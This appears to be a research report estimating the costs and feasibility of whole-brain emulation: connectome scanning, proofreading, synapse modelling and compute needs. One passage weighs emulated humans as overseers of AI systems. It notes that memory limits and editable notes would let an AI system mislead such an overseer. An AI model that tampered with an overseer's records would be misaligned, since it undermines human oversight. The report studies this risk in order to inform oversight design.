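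Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the memo's appendices, as djbinder discloses, so their arithmetic needs checking. One appendix gives the width of a one-millimetre block after 16-fold swelling as 16 centimetres and its volume as four litres. The correct figures are 16 millimetres and about four millilitres. The gel in process at any moment would therefore fill about 27 litres, rather than the appendix's 25 to 30 cubic metres. This error makes the scan look harder than it is, but it doesn't affect the estimate of 16,000 microscopes.

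### Proofreading

In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Even at $10 an hour, a rate that Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreading, this would cost $3 trillion. The cost could be higher, because most neurons in such a small sample are cut off at its edges, and correcting just the nearby branches of a single large neuron in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. It could also be lower, because about 80 percent of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small.

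PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, has sped up proofreading more than any other recent development. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, and a second network then scores how plausible each resulting shape is. On high-quality electron microscope images of mouse cortex, it made proofreading 84 times as fast.

Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, which can't be compared directly with hours per neuron. The rate is exactly 84 times 800, which suggests that it is the volume a human proofreader can check in an hour with PATHFINDER, up from 800 cubic micrometres without it. If so, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours to proofread. Dividing the earlier estimate of 300 billion hours by 84 gives 3.6 billion. At $10 an hour, proofreading would cost $180 billion by the first estimate and $36 billion by the second. PATHFINDER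 therefore makes proofreading affordable for a mouse brain, at about $75 million, but proofreading a human brain would still cost many times as much as the memo's 16,000 microscopes.

Further automation could close that gap, and many experts expect it soon. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software for the male fly connectome that can find 90 percent of the joins between fragments with 20 percent of the human effort. The software also made about 200,000 joins that no person checked, which raised the completeness of the wiring by 1.3 percentage points. People could check only a tiny sample of the software's work on a human brain, so its error rate would have to be very low.

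Protein barcodes would make neurons easier to trace. Researchers use viruses to give each neuron a random combination of genes for marker proteins, then stain the proteins in expanded tissue. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is missing. E11 Bio (2024), the non-profit developing the method for whole mammalian brains, expects it to make connectomes at least 100 times cheaper.

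With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. A human brain has far more neurons than that, so many would share a barcode, but this only matters when the neurons touch. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons, roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Delivering the marker genes to the neurons is a much larger obstacle. A good virus injected into the blood reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the marker proteins, so someone who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before they died.

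### Storing the images

At ten nanometres per voxel and two bytes per voxel, a scan of a human brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). One estimate puts the world's total digital storage in 2025 at 16 zettabytes. The finished wiring diagram would be about a million times smaller than the scan, at roughly two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) by djbinder's estimate, which allows 100 bits per synapse.

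A project could compress the raw images rather than keep them all. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without harming later tracing, and the same compression would reduce the images of a whole brain to about 19 exabytes (19 million terabytes). At the 2023 price of $11 a terabyte, the disks would cost about $200 million. Moving the data is also feasible. A one-year scan would produce around 600 terabits a second before compression and 5 afterwards, while Google has built data centres whose internal networks carry 13,000. Labelling many proteins would multiply the amount of data and the cost of the disks by the number of colours.

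### What has become cheaper since 2023

The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain is changing quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a plan for a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

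Nearly all the savings since then have been in proofreading. An 84-fold improvement would cut its cost to between $83 million and $250 million, about as much as the imaging. Schons now thinks that a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, using PATHFINDER, expansion microscopy and barcodes, though the same essay also gives a cost in "the low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse connectome. No one has tested either estimate on a whole mouse brain.

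Schons multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after it, since the microscopes would already be paid for. This assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading. The $100 billion estimate is 25 times the memo's $4 billion, mainly because Schons extrapolates from current equipment, while the memo's figure is based on a faster microscope that doesn't exist yet.

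### The risk of missing a molecule

Since scanning destroys the brain, anything it leaves out may be lost for good, and that includes molecules as well as connections.

In the 2023 dialogue on uploading, Dalrymple argued that a scan must label the proteins in the membranes of neurons. These proteins, which include ion channels and the receptors that detect chemicals released by other neurons, largely determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Electron microscopes show a synapse's size and shape, but different receptors look the same in the images. Antibodies can mark them, but only one or two kinds in each section. If Dalrymple is right, 190,000 electron microscopes could produce a perfect wiring diagram, but it would not contain enough information to run an emulation.

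Researchers can infer some chemistry from structure, as the fly modellers did for excitation and inhibition. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network to predict the positions of two synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, and it found excitatory synapses with few misses or false alarms. They didn't try this with inhibitory synapses, whose structure is less distinctive. Finding a synapse is also much easier than working out how many receptors of each kind it has.

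Expansion microscopy can measure such proteins directly, but microscopes can separate only about four to six labels in one pass, so each additional set takes another round of staining and imaging. Twenty proteins would take around four passes, and the memo's $4 billion for microscopes would become $16 billion if the scan still had to finish in a year. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. Two hundred would take 40 passes, far more than anyone has done on even a small piece of brain, and the microscopes would cost $160 billion on the same schedule.

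The choice of method also affects whether a mistake can be corrected. Some electron microscopy methods shave or burn away each layer to reach the next, and one of the fast expansion methods dissolves the gel as it goes. Other methods keep the sections on tape or silicon wafers, so technicians can stain them again and re-image regions of interest. Keeping the tissue would be a sensible precaution for the first human scan, but restaining can reveal a molecule that the first scan missed only if the molecule survived the original preparation.

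A cheaper safeguard is to find out beforehand which molecules matter. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording the electrical behaviour of neurons in living mice, then expanding the same tissue and measuring the receptors at their synapses. Researchers could then look for the smallest set of labels that predicts how each synapse behaves.

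## Can a brain map be turned into a mind that thinks and learns?

To run a map of a brain, modellers would need to know how strong each synapse is, how that strength varies from one second to the next, and how it changes as the person learns. Neuroscientists have good rules for what neurons do within a few seconds, but poor rules for what they do over hours and days. An emulated person built on today's rules might be able to talk about their childhood but would not remember what happened to them the day before.

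### What an image of a synapse leaves out

Consider a synapse in the cortex where one neuron excites another. An electron microscope image shows which two cells meet, how large the contact is, and the vesicles (tiny packets of transmitter chemical) on the sending side. It doesn't show what happens when a spike arrives. To a first approximation, the average effect of one spike is

*N* × *p* × *q*

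where *N* is the number of sites that can release a vesicle, *p* is the probability that each site releases one, and *q* is the receiving cell's response to one vesicle. Suppose a synapse has three sites. If *p* is 0.2, a spike releases 0.6 vesicles on average, and about half of all spikes release none. If *p* is 0.8, the synapse is four times as strong and fails less than 1 percent of the time. The two versions could look much the same in the image.

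The size of a synapse helps modellers estimate its strength. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between them. Strength rose in proportion to size. The synapses also had at least 2.7 release sites on average, which makes them more complicated than they are in many models.

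Older recordings from rat cortex were less encouraging. Markram and colleagues found that the strength of connections varied 20-fold and depended only weakly on the number and position of the synapses. They attributed most of the variation to release probability, but *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* points out that their staining hid the exact size of each synapse, so size may also have contributed. *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses using an ultrastructural measurement* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) explains that release probability is hard to measure directly at a single synapse.

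Molecular labels would narrow the possibilities further. Some synapses are silent, meaning that they look normal but produce no ordinary response, and counting receptors could help to identify them. But the count alone does not determine a synapse's strength. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) lists other factors, including how the cell assembles and anchors its receptors and whether it has chemically modified them. The shape and ion channels of the receiving neuron's branch also alter the signal as it travels. The paper proposes training software to turn labelled images into a range of likely values for each synapse, with an accurate measure of uncertainty, but the data to train it does not exist yet.

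Nobody knows how accurate the values would have to be. Random errors partly cancel out. If a neuron had 2,000 equally strong synapses, all active together, and each estimate were wrong by about 50 percent at random, the total input would be wrong by only about 1 percent. An error in the same direction at every synapse would not cancel out, and averaging would not preserve a memory that depended on a few particular synapses.

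### Signalling, from milliseconds to seconds

Researchers understand the fastest processes best. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for how sodium and potassium currents produce a spike, based on experiments in which they held the voltage of a squid's giant axon steady and measured the current. Modellers still use these equations, with more kinds of ion channel. To test a model neuron, researchers inject current into a real neuron in a slice of brain and compare its spikes with the model's.

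The main disagreement is over how much detail a model of each neuron needs. A neuron's branches can process signals separately, so a model that treats the cell as a single point may miss part of what it does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five connected compartments per neuron may be enough in many situations, but very detailed models could need hundreds. The 2026 memo argues that fast signalling is fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because losing some neurons is different from simulating all of them with slightly wrong rules.

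Synapses also change with use over milliseconds to seconds. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's limited resource. If a spike uses half of what is left, three spikes in quick succession produce responses in the ratio 4:2:1, and then the resource recovers. Other synapses get stronger with repeated use. Researchers test such models by making one neuron fire a series of spikes while they record from its partner, and the models fit well. But these changes fade within seconds, so they can't explain how anyone remembers a conversation the next day.

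### Learning, from hours to weeks

The best-known rule for lasting change in synapses is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires up to tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The simple version fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates, so later models are based on several spikes at once or on the calcium that enters the cell. These models reproduce the results of particular laboratory stimulation patterns, but researchers don't know whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life.

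There is good evidence that learning changes particular groups of neurons. Researchers can tag the neurons that are active while a mouse learns something. According to *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines*, reactivating those neurons can make the mouse behave as if it remembers, and inhibiting them impairs recall. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that most studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that the evidence was not conclusive. To build an emulation, a modeller would also need to know how much each synapse should change when a new memory forms, which can't be worked out just from knowing which cells hold an existing one.

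Over days and weeks, the wiring itself changes. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* reports that some spines in the frontal cortex disappear when mice learn to fear a signal, and that new spines form close to where the lost ones had been when the mice learn that the signal is now harmless. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* reports a study that followed inhibitory synapses in mice for two weeks. Fear learning rearranged those on the dendrites and stabilised those at the start of the axon.

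Experiments like these are an exception to the memo's statement that high-resolution methods can image a synapse only once. The statement holds for electron and expansion microscopy, which need dead tissue. Two-photon microscopy uses infrared light to see into living brains, so it can image the same spines repeatedly. *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* reviews how researchers have used it to study learning. However, the method reaches only shallow tissue and captures little of the molecular detail that a scan would. Biologists can watch rewiring happen, but they have no rule that predicts which synapse will appear or vanish next.

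### Life with fixed synapses

Most brain models, including the worm and fly models, hold the long-term strength of every synapse fixed, partly because modellers don't know the right rules for how synapses change and partly because the behaviours they test last only seconds. Adding a bad rule can also be worse than adding none. For example, if neurons that fire together strengthen their connection, they fire together more, and without some stabilising mechanism the connections grow out of control.

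Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs using two human-scale models, both of which leave out long-term plasticity, and note that such emulations could not form new memories. An emulated person without long-term plasticity might seem normal at first. They could recall their wedding and use their professional skills, because those depend on synapses as they were at the scan. They could follow a conversation for as long as ongoing neural activity and short-term synaptic changes kept it in mind, but after a few minutes they would forget how it began. They would be more impaired than the amnesic patient H.M., who could still learn new motor skills with practice.

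This would be a serious handicap for an overseer. Suppose the emulated person can hold five minutes of material in mind and reads 250 words a minute. They could assess about 1,250 words at a time, which is enough for a short exchange but not enough to notice that the last page of a long technical report contradicts the first. The next day, they would not remember which claims they had doubted or what the AI system had promised to fix. They could never become familiar with an AI system built after their scan.

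Written notes would help, but the overseer would have to reread them every few minutes, and anyone who could edit the notes could change what the overseer believed had happened. One advantage of fixed synapses is that operators could restart the overseer from the same state each time, so its values would not drift. This might suit short, self-contained judgements, but supervising a project for weeks would require working plasticity.

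### Recording animals and then mapping them

The most direct way to learn how structure determines behaviour is to record living neurons and then map them, as the MICrONS project did in mouse cortex. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) reports that researchers have matched about 12,000 of the recorded neurons, all excitatory, to their counterparts in the map. But Kording and colleagues argue that most such datasets lack molecular labels, measurements of electrical currents, or experiments that deliberately disturb the neurons, and that software needs all of these to learn what a synapse does.

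To fill in some of the missing data on the fly's visual system, Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring, assumed that the circuit's function was to detect motion, and adjusted the unknown values until the model detected motion. The method is only as good as that assumption, and nobody could specify the function of a whole human brain.

Kording and colleagues suggest the retina as an early test, because researchers can control the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out. They accept that if their method fails even there, the programme fails. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple suggested using organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown from stem cells. An organoid can be thin enough to film while alive, and researchers could then scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces its activity. But an organoid has no particular behaviour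 to check. A worm would allow a better test, since researchers could see whether its emulation remembered where it had learned to look for food. Sandberg worried that with either approach, modellers might keep adjusting their parameters until a wrong model fitted the data.

Learning is harder to study with brain scans than signalling is. A scan shows a synapse at only one moment, so researchers would have to train many animals and scan them at different times afterwards. They would be comparing different animals rather than watching one synapse change.

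### Growing neurons or simulating their molecules

Laboratories could also study plasticity in cultured neurons. Technicians would turn human stem cells into neurons of a chosen type and grow them in trays of tiny wells for one to three months, until they had working synapses. Machines would stimulate the neurons in a set pattern, preserve them minutes or hours later, and image the molecules at their synapses. Each well would yield one measurement of how a neuron in a known condition had changed by then.

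The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Its prices for materials, microscopes and incubators imply totals of about $50 million to $150 million and $5 billion to $15 billion, so the estimates are consistent but rough. More money would buy more wells but would not make neurons mature faster. If the first batch produced a promising rule, testing it on a second would mean growing neurons for another one to three months.

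A third option is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse and work out the rules from physics and chemistry. Bartol and colleagues (2025) simulated one signalling process in a single spine, with about 1,000 molecules. Ten seconds of biological time took roughly 2,400 hours on one processor core. Plasticity takes minutes to hours and involves many more processes, so the memo multiplies the computing time by 1,000 to 100,000. Even on graphics processors, which this software does not yet use, each simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million.

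| Number of measurements | Cultured neurons | Molecular simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5 million | $200 million–$20 billion |
| 1 million | $100 million | $20 billion–$2 trillion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion | $2–200 trillion |

A simulation records every molecule at every step, so one simulation might replace 10 to 100 experiments. At the most favourable end of both ranges, 10,000 simulations would replace a million experiments but cost about twice as much. Better algorithms could make the simulations cheaper than the experiments, perhaps by a wide margin. But a simulation also needs correct reaction rates and a complete list of the molecules involved, and only experiments can confirm those.

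Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Researchers have worked out timing curves for one type of synapse from about 100 recordings, but no one has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. The human brain has perhaps 100 to 1,000 types. Taking 100 measurements of each of 1,000 types in ten chemical conditions would make a million measurements. If the rules also depended on which type of neuron was sending the signal, and each type received signals from 100 others, the total would be 100 million. These assumptions are illustrative, and a small change in them could move the cost from a minor part of the budget to more than the memo's $4 billion for microscopes. Rules from cultured neurons might also not hold in an adult brain, since the cells are young and grow in artificial conditions.

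### Glia, hormones and gene expression

A model would be much simpler if it could ignore everything except neurons and synapses. Dalrymple argues that it can, starting from the speed of thought. People react in a fraction of a second, so each neuron involved must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can't diffuse much further than across a synapse, so longer-range signals must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes. Fast thought must therefore depend on membranes and synapses, including their proteins, and not on slower processes such as switching genes on and off.

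This argument works well for thinking, but learning is slow enough for slow chemistry to matter. Blocking protein synthesis during or soon after training disrupts memory formation, but blocking it six or more days later has no effect on recall. An emulation might therefore be able to use old memories without modelling protein synthesis, but need to model it to form new ones. Drugs and sleep provide similar evidence, since benzodiazepines impair memory formation and lack of sleep impairs consolidation.

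Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are a less certain obstacle. Lisa Thiergart, who took part in the dialogue with Dalrymple and Sandberg, pointed out that they influence synaptic transmission, signal speed and plasticity. Dalrymple put the chance that they would be an obstacle at about 30 percent, compared with 70 percent for membrane proteins. Sandberg expected glia to add more to an emulation's memory requirements than to its processing requirements, because they work slowly, but warned that researchers have studied them far less than neurons.

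An emulation probably doesn't need an exact copy of the body, since people can lose limbs and organs without losing their memories or identity. But hormones and metabolism constantly affect mood and motivation, and an overseer with an unnatural mood might judge badly. A simple simulated body could supply ordinary hormone levels as numbers. Finding out how each type of neuron responds to them is harder.

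The model may not have to include all this chemistry molecule by molecule. A rule that summarised its effects would be enough if the predictions were right. But some of the relevant chemistry may differ between individuals, and Kording and colleagues warn that current antibodies may not detect some of these molecular states and that some may disappear after death.

### Does structure store memories?

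The case for scanning a preserved brain depends on memories surviving in its physical structure, and there is strong evidence that many do. During some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until their brains are electrically silent, and the patients keep their long-term memories. It is less clear which structures hold those memories. In cooled tissue from animals, dendritic spines disappear and return to the same places on rewarming, so something other than the visible spines must preserve at least their positions.

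Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024: 33 experts on the physical basis of memory and 279 people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. Fewer, 45.6 percent, agreed that it would be possible in theory to extract at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules, and 32.1 percent disagreed.

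Respondents also gave probabilities for a brain preserved under ideal conditions:

| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| The brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| An emulation could reproduce the original's memory-based behaviour, using recordings only from other members of the species | 40% |
| The same, with detailed recordings of the individual's own brain cells as well | 62% |

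The 40 percent estimate is the most relevant to human emulation, because doctors could record only a tiny fraction of a living person's neurons. This estimate is oddly close to the first, since recovering a few memories should be much easier than reproducing all memory-based behaviour. Respondents may not have distinguished carefully between the two claims. Answers on the first claim were also split, clustering around 10 percent and 75 percent, which the median doesn't show. The median was 30 percent among memory experts and 50 percent in the conference group, but there were so few experts that the difference could be chance.

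Only 12.1 percent of the experts and 7.3 percent of the conference group responded, so people with unusual views may be over-represented. Some respondents described their answers as speculation. The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists disagree, but it provides little evidence about who is right. It also concerned stored memories, so even if all the optimists were correct, modellers would still need the rules for making new ones.

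### How to test an emulation

Testing can start with single synapses. Kording and colleagues propose that modellers predict a synapse's response from its image, including how the response changes under a drug absent from the training data. Modellers would do the same for whole cells and then for circuits, and publish their criteria before seeing the results. Such tests are demanding because a model that has only learned familiar patterns should fail when something disturbs the system.

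Matching recorded activity is easier, and a model can do it with the wrong mechanism. On the zebrafish dataset ZAPBench, a model receives ten seconds of activity and predicts the next 30, and its score is the average error per neuron. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes another approach. The organisers create artificial brains, give researchers simulated scans and recordings of them, and compare the researchers' reconstructions with the originals. This can expose bad methods, but an artificial brain contains only the mechanisms its designers thought of.

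Researchers could also check an emulation's behaviour. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if it copes with new surroundings, threats and learning tasks just as a real one does. A mere simulation could also pass, so researchers would also need to test neural activity.

The most relevant test for a scanned person would be to recover a known memory from a preserved brain. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer $100,000 to the first team that decodes a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. Nobody had won it by December 2025, and the organisers were still working out what counts as non-trivial. For example, an animal might learn one of several routes through a maze, and researchers who had not seen the training would have to identify the route from its brain. A human volunteer could instead memorise a secret before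 the scan and tell no one.

An emulated person who knew the secret would have passed a test of old memory. To test new memory, researchers would have to teach them something and ask about it a day, a week and a month later. If the emulation ran at the speed of a biological brain, testing whether an overseer could remember a month's work would take a month.

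## How much computing would an emulated person need, and how fast could one think?

djbinder estimated in a 2026 memo that one emulated person would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, the AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Renting them would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and the emulated person would think at most about five times as fast as a biological one. That speed looks optimistic. The hardware figure is plausible for one model of the neuron, though its lower end depends on an untested shortcut. The arithmetic would need only a few hundred chips with simpler neuron models, but could need more than 200,000 with very detailed ones.

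### How detailed is each neuron?

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications) a second, depending on how much biological detail the model had to include. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirements "radically uncertain", but work out two cases to give a sense of scale.

In the simple case, each neuron is modelled as a single voltage that leaks and resets when it crosses a threshold, as in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues. Simulating a millisecond of one such neuron's activity takes 4 to 40 operations. In the detailed case, each neuron is divided into five connected compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses strengthen or weaken over seconds as they are used. This takes about 3,450 operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond.

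Nobody knows which case is closer to what an emulation needs, but some evidence favours more detail. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that Israeli and Dutch researchers, using computer models and AI tools, found that single human neurons can do more complex computations than those of other mammals. If so, a neuron model that works in a mouse might be too simple for a person. However, an emulation only has to reproduce what neurons actually do in a working brain, which may be less complex than what they are capable of.

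### Counting the operations

The memo uses the detailed case. The program advances the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it takes 10,000 steps for each second of brain time. Each synapse needs about eight operations per step, or 80,000 a second:

- Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million = 0.03 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98 percent of it. An H100 can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 H100s.

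Nvidia's chips are much faster than this at AI work, at around 1,000 trillion operations a second, because they have special circuits called tensor cores for multiplying large tables of numbers. A brain simulation can't use tensor cores, because its connections are sparse and irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues give Colossus, a cluster that xAI built with 100,000 H100s, a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ operations a second, several times what the detailed case needs. Without tensor cores, the cluster would manage about 6.7 × 10¹⁸, or half of what that case needs.

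Moving the data is harder still. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the program reads every synapse at every step, the chips have to read 27 exabytes a second. One H100 reads about three terabytes a second from its main memory, so this would take nine million H100s. Even if the program skipped nine in ten of those reads, it would need 900,000.

### Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives

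Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. A neuron in the cortex fires between one and five times a second on average. If it fires once, each of its synapses has a spike to process in only one of the 10,000 steps. Between spikes, each number that describes a synapse decays by a known formula. After a time t, it has been multiplied by e^(−t/τ), where τ is a constant. The program can therefore ignore the synapse until the next spike arrives and then work out its current state in a single calculation.

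The memo counts about 100 operations for each arriving spike. At one spike a second, simulating a synapse takes 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, or 800 times fewer. At three spikes a second, it takes about 270 times fewer.

The total falls by much less than this, because the voltage and ion channels of a detailed neuron change all the time and the program still has to update every neuron at every step. At one spike a second, the synapses now need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but the neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷, so the total is 44 times lower than before. Real programs also lose time because the targets of a neuron are scattered through the memory of thousands of chips. The memo allows for this by assuming a saving of 10-fold to 50-fold, with a central figure of 25-fold.

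Neither case includes long-term plasticity, so the memo doubles the arithmetic to account for it. It then assumes numbers are stored in 16 bits, which gives about three significant digits and lets an H100 work twice as fast. The arithmetic should then need about 9,000 H100s, but the memo gives 5,000 because it counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, as both fewer operations and faster chips. The mistake doesn't change the memo's hardware estimate, because memory requires more chips than arithmetic does.

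### Why memory becomes the limit

A computer has to store a synapse whether or not the synapse is active. Adding long-term plasticity doubles the storage from 16 bytes per synapse to 32, because the program has to keep track of recent activity and half-finished changes. 170 trillion synapses would then need 5.4 petabytes, or about 3.5 petabytes using 16-bit numbers where possible. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the smaller figure would fill about 44,000 of them.

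The lower figures in the memo's range come from pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses from the model. The memo rounds the number of chips down in each case and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| | No pruning | Moderate pruning | Aggressive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3.5 petabytes | 2 petabytes | 1 petabyte |
| H100s needed to hold it | 44,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Memo's rounded figure | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
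| Cost per hour | $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per year | $700 million | $350 million | $175 million |

Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after pruning. Reaching one petabyte would mean discarding about 70 percent of the scanned synapses, some of which might hold memories. The unpruned figure is therefore the safest of the three, but even it could be too low. If the variables for learning need more than 16 bits, the total rises to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. The count of 170 trillion synapses is also at the low end. With 520 trillion, the highest count implied by the estimates in the opening section, the central figure of 20,000 chips would rise to about 60,000.

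### Running costs

At the central figure of $40,000 an hour, running one emulated person all year would cost about $350 million, and running a hundred would cost about $35 billion. An hour of thought would cost $40,000 at ordinary human speed and $8,000 at five times that speed. The memo puts the cost of a senior professional at about $200 an hour. If an emulated person needed sleep to consolidate memories, about a third of the money would be spent on running them while they slept.

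Buying the hardware could be cheaper than renting it. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so by these figures it could barely run one emulated person without pruning. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer of this class. Spread over five years, that is $120 million a year before electricity and staff, or about a third of the memo's central figure. None of these sums includes the computing needed to fit the model to experimental data before running it, which Zanichelli and colleagues did not try to estimate because it varies so much.

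### Simpler neurons, or more detailed ones

In the simple case, simulating a whole brain's neurons takes between 3.4 × 10¹⁴ and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which 5 to 50 H100s could supply. Even at 100 operations for every spike that reaches a synapse, the synapses would require only about 250 more H100s, so a few hundred chips could do all the arithmetic.

The memory needed doesn't shrink nearly as much, because the brain has just as many synapses. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, store each synapse in seven bytes: four for its strength, one for its delay and two to identify its target. At that size, 170 trillion synapses would take up 1.2 petabytes. They would fill the memory of 15,000 H100s but leave nearly all of the chips' processing power unused, so machines with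 more memory and less processing power would be a better choice. These synapses don't change, so adding long-term plasticity would take more memory.

More detailed neurons would raise the estimate. With 500 compartments each instead of five, they would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the program couldn't skip the moments when a neuron is quiet. That would take about 230,000 H100s and cost $460,000 an hour. Arithmetic would again be the limit, and pruning synapses would hardly help.

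### The speed limit

Each step of the detailed model depends on the one before, so a computer must run the steps in order. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time. To run at N times real time, the computer must finish each step in 100/N microseconds, which is 20 microseconds at five times real time and 10 microseconds at ten times.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Updating them once takes about 1.5 billion operations, which an H100 working with 16-bit numbers can do in about 11 microseconds. At five times real time, each update step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for handling spikes and sending them between chips. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, too short even to update the neurons. At a hundred times, it is one microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross a single link in a supercomputer's network. The memo therefore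 puts the practical ceiling at around five times real time.

Reaching five times real time would require almost perfect efficiency. With 20,000 chips, updating the neurons would use 57 percent of every chip's peak speed, before any spikes were sent. The memo's own hardware estimate is less optimistic because it allows for a lot of time lost to scattered memory access and communication. It implies that 20,000 chips would take about 46 microseconds per step, so the emulated person would think about twice as fast as a biological one. The cheapest system also couldn't reach the highest speed. With only 10,000 chips, each would have twice as many neurons to update, which would take 23 microseconds per step, too long for five times real time even at peak speed.

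A funder could pay for more speed. With 40,000 chips, updating the neurons would take under six microseconds, and the emulation could conceivably run at ten times real time. Adding chips eventually stops helping, because the chips have to exchange more messages. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips in their simulation of a small piece of cortex, its speed fell from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 times.

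The memo is too strict in assuming that all the chips must synchronise after every step. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, and the program doesn't need to deliver it before it would have arrived. In *CerebroSim*, a simulation on the scale of the human brain (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the average delay is about 76 steps, although the shortest is one. The software sends spikes with longer delays in the background while the processors work on later steps. This helps with slow networks but doesn't reduce the time needed to update neurons.

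### The largest simulations so far

No simulation on the scale of a human brain has come close to real time.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on Japan's K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 times slower than real time |
| Human-scale cerebellum, also on the K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 times slower |
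| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 times slower |
| CerebroSim, on China's LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

The first of these figures comes from a survey of earlier work in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), and the next two from Zanichelli and colleagues. Speeds have improved a great deal, but the memo's estimate requires another large jump. The Digital Twin Brain has less than a third of the synapses in the memo's model, its neurons are the simple kind, and it has no long-term plasticity. It still ran at least 65 times slower than real time on 14,000 processors. By the memo's estimate, a much more complicated model would run in real time or faster on 20,000.

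Part of the difference arises because the Digital Twin Brain's processors had only 16 gigabytes of memory each. Its neurons also fired 7 to 30 times a second, well above the one to five that the memo assumes, and more spikes require more computation. The rest of the improvement would have to come from better chips and software, and nobody has tested it.

CerebroSim, the largest of the four simulations, ran on 18,432 nodes that could in theory do 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but Feng and colleagues sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or about 1 percent of that peak. If the memo's model also reached only about 1 percent of peak on 20,000 H100s, updating the neurons would take about a thousand microseconds per step, and the emulated person would think ten times slower than a biological one. That is probably too pessimistic, because simulating detailed neurons takes more arithmetic for each number the chip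 fetches from memory, which makes it easier to keep the chip busy.

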